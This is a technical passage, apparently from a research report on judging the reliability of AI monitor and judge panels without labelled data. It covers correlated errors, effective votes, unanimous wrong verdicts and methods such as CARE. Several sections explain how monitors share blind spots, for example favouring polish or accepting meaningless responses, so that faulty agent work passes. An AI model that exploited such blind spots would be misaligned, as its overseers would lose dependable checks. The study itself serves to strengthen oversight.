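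Under conditional independence, cov(A,B) × cov(C,D) equals cov(A,D) × cov(B,C), because both products contain the same four Js and the same powers of π(1 − π). Shared errors between A and B break this equality. For each pair, the algorithm sums the absolute differences between such products across the rest of the panel, and a high total suggests that the pair shares a teacher.

It then sorts the classifiers into groups and applies an independence model twice. It first treats each group's teacher as the hidden truth and estimates the teacher's verdicts, then treats the teachers as monitors and estimates the actual truth.

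With four monitors, A and B always get the same total as C and D, so the method cannot resolve the ambiguity in the earlier example. With the fifth monitor, E, the total for A and B is three times the total for C and D. But the verdicts, and therefore the totals, would be the same if C, D and E were the monitors that shared errors.

Jaffe and colleagues tested the method on data from a competition to find cancer mutations in DNA. One data set had verdicts from 124 classifiers. They measured the combined verdict's balanced error, which is the average of its miss rate and false-alarm rate.

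| Data set | Majority vote | Independence model | Groups with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Giving the independence model each classifier's exact error rates did not reduce its balanced error on any of the three data sets, because it still counted the verdicts of similar classifiers as separate evidence. In simulations with 20 classifiers, the group method performed nearly as well as the best possible method when up to six of them shared a teacher. Larger groups were harder to detect, and the method performed worse.

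### Gains from modelling dependence between AI judges

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) argue in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that Jaffe and colleagues' groups with separate teachers may not suit AI judges, whose training data, designs and prompts can overlap in many ways. They instead use an Ising model, which gives every pair of judges a coupling, a number that makes joint "yes" verdicts more likely if positive and less likely if negative.

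In one of their examples, two of three judges usually agree with each other and the third often differs from them. For one unusual combination of votes, the independence model gives a 97% probability that the answer is "yes". The correct probability is 4%, even though the model has the correct error rates for each judge.

The couplings can be the same for good and bad items or differ between them. With six judges, the first version has 28 unknowns and the second has 43, to estimate from 63 free numbers. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted both versions to the verdicts of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, without using the labels. They then compared the combined verdicts with the labels.

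| Task | Majority vote | Independence model | Same couplings | Different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Balasubramanian and colleagues adjusted the method's settings by hand "for best performance". A company without labels could not tune them by checking accuracy. Balasubramanian and colleagues also recommend looking for residual correlations before choosing a more complex model, but simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues suggest that these correlations can point to the wrong judges.

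*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the causes of shared errors more directly. The method assumes that judges' scores depend on the quality of an answer and on other hidden factors, such as its length or style. One version, for numerical scores, starts with the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of judges is related after accounting for all the others. It splits this matrix into a few direct links between judges and a small number of factors that affect many judges. It then takes the strongest factor to be quality and weights the judges accordingly.

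The other version, for yes-or-no questions, divides the judges into three groups that it treats as independent. Like the three-monitor formulas, it uses how often each combination of verdicts occurs across the groups, but it distinguishes four kinds of item: good or bad, each with or without the distracting feature.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with 11 to 20 small judges on 12 human-labelled datasets. On all six that used numerical scores, it had the lowest error, on average 17% lower than simple averaging. The largest reduction they report is 26.8% compared with majority voting, on a benchmark called UltraFeedback. Compared with simple averaging, the reduction on that benchmark was only 9%.

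On five of the other six benchmarks, at least one version of CARE beat every competing method, but the better version differed between benchmarks. On SHP, a benchmark of human preferences, one version matched 70% of the labels and the other only 54%, compared with 63% for majority voting. A company without labels couldn't tell which version would work better on its own data. Dawid and Skene's independence model was also unreliable, matching about 55% of the labels on two benchmarks where majority voting matched 70%.

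These benchmark results all measure how often the combined verdict is right, so they do not show that the methods estimate each judge's error rates correctly.

### A factor that every judge shares

If every judge prefers polished answers, none of these methods can distinguish polish from quality using the verdicts alone. In the model of Jaffe and colleagues, all the judges would share one teacher, which responds to polish. Jaffe and colleagues note that a model with a single teacher can be identical to Dawid and Skene's model, with the teacher in place of the truth. Two teachers are also too few, for the same reason that two monitors are.

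Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that if judges share a hidden factor, a method that assumes independence can remain worse than the best possible method even with infinitely many judges. But their best possible method already knows how the factor and the truth affect the verdicts, and the proof does not show that an algorithm could learn this from unlabelled verdicts. An Ising model fitted to such verdicts could use its two hidden classes to separate polished answers from clumsy ones, and use the couplings between judges to account for the agreement that comes from the answers' quality.

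In CARE, Zhao and colleagues identify quality by assuming that it is the strongest influence the judges share and that other factors are weaker or affect only some judges. If length affects all the judges more than quality does, CARE treats length as quality.

The proof for numerical scores also requires the factors to be orthogonal, which means that the products of each judge's weight on quality and its weight on the other factor must add up to zero across the panel. If every judge gives higher scores both to better answers and to longer ones, all the products are positive, so they cannot add up to zero. The proof allows for small departures from this condition, but the departure would be large if all the judges strongly preferred longer answers.

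Zhao and colleagues also tested CARE on a weakness that many judges share. Earlier research had found that judges often accept meaningless responses, such as a single punctuation mark or the words "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted 44% to 67% of these responses, depending on which of six tricks was used. CARE accepted none for two of the tricks, but 37% to 50% for the other four.

When quality may not be the strongest shared factor, Zhao and colleagues suggest either choosing the factor that affects the judges most evenly or using a small set of items with human ratings. The first option doesn't help if length affects the judges as evenly as quality does. The second requires a verified sample, and Albert and Dodd also turned to partial verification in their later work.

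## How often do AI judges make the same mistakes?

Researchers often can't tell from verdicts alone which monitors share errors, but they can measure shared errors directly on items whose correct answers they know. Software engineers faced the same question long before AI judges existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each output. With three programs, the vote is correct as long as at least two are right. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the idea.

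The vote helps only if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them through a million tests. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Critics argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that this was conjecture without experimental support, and that they had rejected independence only for their own programs.

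### Measures of shared mistakes

The simplest measure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong options at random would match a third of the time. The measure is useless for yes-or-no verdicts, because two monitors that are both wrong about an item must have given the same verdict.

Another approach is to count how often two models are both right or both wrong, and adjust for chance. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. If they actually match on 90%, the same correction that kappa uses gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement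 and accounting for how much probability each model gives to each option.

Studies of judges more often use the error correlation, r. This is the ordinary correlation between two judges' errors on the same items, with each wrong verdict scored as 1 and each right one as 0. Two judges that are each wrong on 32.5% of items would both be wrong on about 11% of items if their errors were unrelated, and on about 19% if r were 0.391.

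The average correlation in a panel of k judges can be converted into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

This formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k, but averaging correlated errors reduces it by less, and the effective number of votes is how many independent judges would give the same reduction. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, it is

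9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

More judges with the same correlation could never provide more than 1/r votes, which is 2.6 here.

Two monitors can have a high error correlation even when they are conditionally independent. Suppose half of all items are bad, and each monitor misses 50% of the bad items and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. If the monitors are conditionally independent, their errors have a correlation of 0.32, because nearly all of their mistakes are on bad items. To test conditional independence, we need to measure the correlation separately among bad items and among good items.

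### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly with data from two public leaderboards. On one, Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random wrong answers. On the other, run by Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. There, two wrong models chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random wrong answers, and every pair of models was above the chance level.

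Common origins explain only part of why models agree on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered more. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two Helm models of average accuracy from different developers, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

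Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. A company that replaces its monitors with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer errors, but the monitors may have a larger share of those errors in common.

These models were answering questions, but Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether the answers of 39 models were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and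 colleagues found a similar bias when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. Less accurate models got scores that were too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models had made the same mistake.

If several monitors tend to make the same mistakes as the agent they check, they will probably all pass its faulty work.

### Nine judges, then 32

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured error correlations among nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, the judges had to say whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives the 2.18 effective votes calculated above.

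All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The judges all gave the same label on 319 pairs, and that label was right for 90.9% of them and wrong for the other 29, which are among the 51.

The correlation was also high among pairs with the same correct label, ranging from about 0.34 for "neither" to 0.48 for "contradiction". The judges' errors were therefore not conditionally independent, and the overall correlation was not only due to some labels being harder than others.

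Kohli also tested whether better ways of combining the verdicts would help. The table shows how often each method matched the correct label on MNLI and three other benchmarks. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judges pick the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, they pick the better of two chatbot answers.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
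| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid and Skene's model | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid and Skene's model beat the majority vote on only one benchmark, by 0.8 points, and did worse on MNLI, as we would expect if the model treats shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Even weights based on the correct labels hardly helped. Weights that also accounted for the correlations raised accuracy to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. Kohli expects methods such as CARE, which model the causes of shared errors, to face the same limit, but did not test them.

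The best single judge did better than the panel on three of the four benchmarks, but a company without labels wouldn't know which judge was best.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 mostly newer models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. More than three times as many judges provided no more effective votes:

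| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, 32 judges | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Error correlation, nine judges | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Error correlation, 32 judges | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The correlations for the 32 judges follow from their effective votes. They are higher than those for the nine older judges on every task, which fits the trend that Goel and colleagues found. However, the larger panel also has more models from the same developer, such as five from OpenAI, which may explain some of the increase. On a separate set of 1,000 online comments, 32 judges labeling each comment as toxic or not provided only 1.68 effective votes.

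### How often is a unanimous panel wrong?

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports much better results for unanimous answers, at least in mathematics. Four models from different developers each solved every problem once, without seeing one another's work. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the panel was unanimous 85% of the time, and 99.5% of its unanimous answers were correct. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the panel never agreed on a wrong answer.

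This was because a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so models that fail on the same problem often give different ones. The models' errors were still correlated, with an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different developers, higher than among Kohli's nine judges.

Liu's formula for unanimous errors multiplies the probability that all the models are wrong by the probability that they all choose the same wrong answer. Suppose four models are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.47. Under Liu's assumptions, all four are wrong on 6.4% of problems, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. If each model gives the most popular wrong answer half the time it errs, all four give that answer on 0.4% of problems.

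A monitor that only flags or passes an item can be wrong in just one way, so the figure for such monitors would be the full 6.4%. When outputs have a short final answer, a company could therefore learn more from agreement by having its monitors solve the task themselves and comparing their answers. This would not work for 220 changes to a program, where many different solutions may be correct.

Liu's panel did worse on multiple-choice questions and science. The four models were unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 problems in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Six of those answers were wrong, which is 3% of all the problems but about 23% of the unanimous answers. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and mostly has ten options per question, about 30% of unanimous answers were wrong.

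Some of these errors may not be real. Liu examined the six GPQA cases and found that two answers were correct but formatted differently from the key. A third gave an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram. The panel's majority answer matched the key on only 37% of GPQA and 46% of MMLU-Pro, which is low for models of this generation, so the grading may have rejected other correct answers too.

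Unanimous errors can also come from how a company sets up its monitors. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, used four models to search 15,600 annual reports of American companies for debt covenant thresholds. These are numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. The models all read the same selected passages under the same instructions and gave the same verdict on about 89% of the reports.

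Gun then had two stronger models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read a sample of 420 reports in full. Of the 140 sampled reports that all four models had flagged, 138 contained a threshold. But an estimated 5% of the reports that none of the four had flagged also contained one (95% interval: 2.5% to 9.2%). Together, the four models missed about one in eight of the reports that contained a threshold.

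Gun traced all 16 of the misses in the sample to something the models had in common:

- In eight cases, the threshold was of a kind that the prompt did not ask for.
- In five, it was outside the passages that the models received.
- In two, it was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers.
- In one, all four models found the threshold, but the software discarded their quotations because the sentence ran across a page break.

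Half of these misses arose because Gun's definition of a threshold differed from the prompt's. Under a narrower definition, the estimated share of unflagged reports with a threshold falls from 5% to about 1%.

Gun also fitted Dawid and Skene's model to the four models' verdicts. The fit put their sensitivities at 87% to 93%, although none can be above about 88% if all four miss the same one in eight reports that contain a threshold. For each report that none of the four had flagged, the fit gave a chance of less than 0.01% that it contained a threshold, whereas the full readings suggest about 5%.

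Agreement between the models didn't reveal a large change in their shared errors either. Gun compared the models' results with and without the loan contracts attached to some of the reports. Including the contracts raised the share of reports that each model flagged by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points.

In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI judges, made by combining seven models with three prompts each, checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the color is silver". The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges. Yet an expert who checked 100 unanimous verdicts found no errors.

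There are two reasons to be careful with this result. With no errors in 100 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Scarinci and colleagues had also generated each description with an intended label, and the expert's sample included only verdicts that matched it, so those verdicts were supported by a separate source of information as well as by 21 judges.

The next table brings together the results for unanimous panels.

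| Task | Panel | Unanimous verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AIME competition problems | 4 models | 0% |
| MATH problems | 4 models | 0.5% |
| GPQA science problems | 4 models | 23% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 4 models | 30% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 9 judges | 9% |
| Reports that no model flagged | 4 models | 5% |
| Product descriptions | 21 judges | 0 of 100 checked |

The number of judges is a poor guide to how reliable a unanimous verdict is. The same four models made almost no unanimous errors in mathematics but many on multiple-choice questions, so a company can't assume that a result from one kind of task will hold for another.

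### Hard items, doubtful labels and shared prompts

Judges can make the same mistakes simply because some items are harder for all of them. To test this, Kohli sorted the sentence pairs into thirds by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors within each third. This preserved the effect of difficulty but removed any other connection between the judges. The average correlation between their errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060, which suggests that difficulty explains a small part of it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

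Disagreement among people only roughly indicates what a model finds hard, so difficulty may explain more of the judges' shared errors than Kohli's test suggests. But shared difficulty is as much a problem for estimating error rates as a common blind spot, because both violate conditional independence.

Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious problem for these studies, because they can make correct answers look like shared errors. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, two perfect models will appear to make the same mistake on each of those questions. The effect is largest for accurate models, which have few real errors, so it could explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found.

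In Gun's study, twelve models from nine developers looked for debt covenants in 500 documents, and Gun compared their verdicts with those of a stronger model. In 11 documents, all twelve disagreed with the stronger model. Gun read these and found that the stronger model was wrong in seven, the twelve were wrong in two, and the other two were unclear. Correcting the seven errors barely changed the overall result. Before and after the correction, a typical pair of models was wrong on the same document more than five times as often as it would be if the models' errors were independent.

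Other labels are doubtful because annotators disagree. On 22 of the 51 sentence pairs that all of Kohli's judges got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators chose the most common label. But the judges also shared errors on clear cases. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 between the judges' errors.

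Li and colleagues compared the panel's mix of labels with the annotators' mix, so they didn't have to choose a single correct label. By this measure, 32 judges were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people, depending on the task.

Shared prompts can also cause shared errors. Kohli found almost the same correlation after rewording the prompt or changing the order of the labels, and a higher one, 0.456, when the judges reasoned step by step. But all nine judges received each new prompt, so this doesn't show how giving them different prompts would affect the correlation. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by reordering the options for one judge at a time. Some of that judge's labels changed, but in 86 of 91 comparisons its errors remained more closely related to the other judges' errors than if the labels had changed at random.

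Better instructions or more complete passages could have prevented most of Gun's misses. A company can fix such errors once it knows about them, but it can't remove a blind spot that models from several developers acquired in training.

### What does mixing developers achieve?

The clearest benefit of a mixed panel is over asking the same model several times. Liu measured the error correlation for three kinds of panel:

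| Panel | Error correlation | Maximum effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Different models from one developer | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Models from different developers | 0.47 | 2.1 |

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 for repeated verdicts from the same judge. Taking the majority of five verdicts from a small Qwen model, instead of a single verdict, raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different judges also did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent.

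Knowing whether two monitors come from the same developer is a poor guide to whether they share errors, so choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. Only two pairs shared a developer, but the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. Correlations also varied widely among such pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout had one of 0.16.

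Scarinci and colleagues found that three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Liu found that panels of different models beat repeated answers from one model by 12 to 17 percentage points on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, but this advantage almost disappeared on the 2025 problems and on GPQA.

Studies differ on whether a mixed panel beats its best member. None of Scarinci and colleagues' 21 judges beat the panel, whereas Kohli's best judge usually beat its panel. One reason may be that Scarinci and colleagues accepted the intended label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, so when both were wrong, the panel was scored as correct. Liu also notes that a panel may not beat its best member if the others are much weaker.

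Choosing judges by their errors may work better than choosing them by their developers. Li and colleagues examined every panel of five or seven from their 32 judges, and found that the most accurate individual judges never formed the best panel. Replacing one or two of them with less accurate judges that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. But they selected and tested these panels on the same labelled items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. A company with no verified sample couldn't select judges this way, because it wouldn't know which verdicts were mistakes.

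## How close do label-free accuracy estimates come for machine classifiers?

Shared errors bias any estimate that relies on verdicts alone, but a biased estimate can still be close enough to use. Machine-learning researchers have measured how close such estimates come by hiding a data set's labels (the correct answers), estimating the classifiers' accuracy from their predictions, and then using the labels to check the estimates.

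A company might want to rank its monitors, combine their verdicts into the best joint verdict on each item, or state each monitor's error rate. Ranking is the least demanding, because it needs only the correct order. A joint verdict needs roughly correct weights, since a mistake in them matters only if it changes the verdict. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, the probabilities after one round of Dawid and Skene's algorithm differed from the final ones by up to two percentage points, but every item already had its final verdict. Stating an error rate is hardest, because any bias in the estimate makes the stated rate wrong by the same amount.

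### Turning agreement rates into error rates

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), start from the fact that two yes-or-no classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. Write e(A) for the share of items that A gets wrong, e(AB) for the share that A and B both get wrong, and a(AB) for the share on which they agree. Then

a(AB) = 1 − e(A) − e(B) + 2 e(AB)

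If the errors are independent, e(AB) is e(A) × e(B), and three classifiers give three equations for three unknowns:

(1 − 2e(A))² = (2a(AB) − 1) × (2a(AC) − 1) / (2a(BC) − 1)

As in the covariance formulas for three monitors, the terms for B and C cancel. In the earlier example, three monitors each had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so each was wrong on 12% of the items and each pair agreed on 79.2%. The equation gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly below the true 12%, because conditionally independent monitors don't have exactly independent errors across all items.

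The equation also can't separate the 20% miss rate from the 10% false-alarm rate, because an agreement rate doesn't show whether two monitors both flagged an item or both passed it. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises this loss of information.

If classifiers' errors can be dependent, there are too many unknown error rates to solve for from agreement rates alone. Four classifiers have 15 error rates, counting the joint rates for every pair, every trio and all four, but only 11 agreement rates. Only seven of those 11 add information, because the three pairwise rates in a trio determine how often all three agree. Platanios and colleagues therefore choose the solution that fits the agreement rates and has errors closest to independent, and they require every error rate to be below 50%.

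The method was tested on two data sets. In the first, four classifiers decided whether a phrase belonged to a category such as "river", using different evidence, such as the phrase's spelling or the verbs that appear with it. There were 15 categories, with about 20,000 labelled phrases each. In the second, classifiers had to tell which of two passages from a novel a person was reading during a brain scan. The table shows how far the estimated error rates were from the true ones on average, in percentage points. The last column is for a second method, which finds the error rates that make the predictions most probable.

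| | Errors closest to independent | Most probable predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases, all examples | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Phrases, 50 examples per category | 0.8 | 20.1 |
| Brain scans, four classifiers | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Brain scans, eight classifiers | 4.4 | 32.0 |

The first method also ranked the four phrase classifiers correctly in all 15 categories, even though pairs of them were wrong together roughly nine times as often as independent classifiers would be. Assuming full independence for three of the classifiers gave an average deviation of 2.8 points. The method may have succeeded partly because errors were rare. In three of the five categories with published charts, every classifier was wrong less than 10% of the time, so even heavily shared errors affected few phrases.

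Platanios and colleagues suspect that the second method did badly because their software got stuck on poor solutions. But the method has more unknowns than equations, so many solutions make the predictions equally probable, and even perfect software could not have identified the true one.

Preferring the solution with the most independent errors is also an assumption, and it fails when monitors copy each other. Suppose that in the three-monitor example B always repeats A's verdict, and each monitor is still wrong on 12% of the items. The solution with the most independent errors then has A and B never wrong and C wrong on 20.8% of the items, which is the same mistake the latent class model made.

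*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) later supplemented agreement rates with logical constraints between questions. If nothing can be both a city and a person, a set of predictions that puts one phrase in both categories must contain an error. On four data sets, the method's estimates were within a few percent of the true accuracy. Similar checks could be applied to AI monitors, for example when they approve two answers that contradict each other. Such checks can expose an error that every monitor shares, but not if the monitors' judgments are consistent with each other across all the questions.

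### Why ranking needs less information

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, rank classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. This gives the same order as J. They assume conditional independence, under which the covariance between any two monitors is proportional to the product of their Js. The whole table of covariances then comes from a single list of numbers, one per monitor. Mathematicians call this list the table's leading eigenvector, and sorting it ranks the monitors. (The diagonal of the table, where each monitor meets itself, doesn't follow the pattern, so Parisi and colleagues first replace it with estimates that do.)

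The list gives the Js only up to a common factor, which depends on the unknown base rate. For example, the same covariances could come from monitors with Js of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 if 20% of the items are bad, or 0.93, 0.67 and 0.40 if 10% are. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the best monitor is mediocre in the first and nearly perfect in the second. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) go from ranking classifiers to estimating their accuracies by also using the joint verdicts of three classifiers at a time, which is how the three-monitor formulas find the base rate.

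Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 independent classifiers, some of them worse than chance, on 600 items. The most accurate classifier came first in their label-free ranking in at least 80% of runs and placed in the top five in more than 99%. The results were as good when a third of the classifiers belonged to a "cartel" built to match a target unrelated to the truth.

A cartel needn't be deliberate, since monitors that all respond to polish instead of quality would produce the same pattern. The result depends on the sum of the squared Js in each group, with the cartel's Js measured against its own target. An honest monitor with a J of 0.5 adds 0.25 to its group's sum, while a cartel member that always matches the target adds 1. If the target is as common as the truth, three such members outweigh 11 honest monitors. The ranking would then put the cartel first and make the honest monitors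 look worthless.

Parisi and colleagues also trained 33 classifiers on each of 17 real data sets. Where the classifiers were roughly independent, the leading eigenvector accounted for more than 80% of the table of covariances. This share averaged only 51% on a group of data sets where many classifiers were close to chance. A company can calculate the share without labels and use a low value as a warning, but a high value offers limited reassurance because a panel made up entirely of one cartel would also produce it.

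For joint verdicts, Dawid and Skene's algorithm started from a vote weighted by the eigenvector. This worked as well as or better than starting from the majority vote on every data set, including those where many classifiers made identical errors.

### Two training runs of one network

Other researchers have compared two training runs of the same neural network. The runs produce slightly different networks because each starts from random settings and sees the examples in a random order. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the share of new items on which two such networks disagree is close to the share that each gets wrong. In principle, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from zero to twice the error rate.

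The next table shows their averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories.

| What differed between the runs | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples and starting settings | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training examples only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting settings only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

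Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate between two runs equals the error rate of a single run, on average, if the runs, taken together, are calibrated. Calibrated means, for example, that among items that 80% of runs label "bad", 80% are bad. Two random runs disagree on such an item with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A random run is wrong if it chooses "good" for a bad item (0.8 × 0.2) or "bad" for a good one (0.2 × 0.8), which also adds up to 32%.

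If only 60% of these items were bad, the runs would still disagree on 32% but be wrong on 44%. Calibration also requires the runs to be right whenever they all agree, so it rules out unanimous errors, which are the most dangerous kind in a panel of monitors.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal tested 25 networks and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased, even on data like the training data. It was worse still on a data set that included images from another source. Calibration was therefore least reliable where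 a warning about errors would be most useful.

In their results, the gap between disagreement and the error rate levelled off as disagreement increased, although calibration continued to worsen. Calibration error sets only an upper limit on the gap, which can be much smaller. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with different starting settings, the limit was about 10 percentage points, while the actual gap was 3. Disagreement can thus be a better estimate than the theory guarantees, but nobody has explained when to expect this.

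Platanios and colleagues' first equation implies that two yes-or-no monitors, each with an error rate of e, disagree on 2e − 2e(AB) of the items, where e(AB) is the share of items both get wrong. This equals e only if each monitor shares exactly half of its errors with the other, so the method requires that amount of overlap. On the company's 220 changes, the monitors disagreed 4% of the time in both scenarios, although their average error rate was 5% in the first and 30% in the second.

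The next table applies the same equation to two monitors that are each wrong on 20% of items, using error correlations measured for AI judges.

| Pair of monitors | Error correlation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar pair in Kohli's panel | 0.16 | 27% |
| Average pair in Kohli's panel | 0.39 | 20% |
| Most similar pair in Kohli's panel | 0.60 | 13% |
| Same judge asked twice, lowest correlation | 0.66 | 11% |
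| Same judge asked twice, highest correlation | 0.97 | 1% |

The match for the average pair is a coincidence, because a correlation of 0.39 is close to the value at which half of the errors are shared. Asking one judge twice is the cheapest way to imitate two training runs, but the resulting estimate of the judge's accuracy would be far too high.

### From familiar data to new data

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, study the easier problem of predicting classifiers' accuracy on a new kind of data when labels exist for an old kind. Earlier research had found that if many networks' accuracy on the new data is plotted against their accuracy on the old, the points often lie on a straight line, after a standard rescaling of the percentages. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, lies on almost the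 same line. Since measuring agreement requires no labels, they could find the line from agreement and use it to predict each network's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on the old.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photos, the agreement line predicts 81.4% accuracy for a network with 90% accuracy on the old photos. The line through the true accuracies gives 80.6%.

The table compares the method's average error, in percentage points, with the error from treating disagreement as the error rate.

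| New data | Do the points lie on a line? | Line method | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Yes | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Yes | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Photos with artificial snow | Yes | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Satellite images | Yes | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife camera images | No | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Tumour tissue | No | 5.5 | 6.8 |

This method can be checked without labels, unlike Jiang and colleagues' calibration condition. If the agreement points don't lie on a line, the accuracy points probably don't either, and the company knows not to trust the prediction. The check relies on a pattern that Baek and colleagues observed in neural networks but did not prove. For other types of classifier, such as nearest-neighbour methods, the lines for agreement and accuracy had different slopes.

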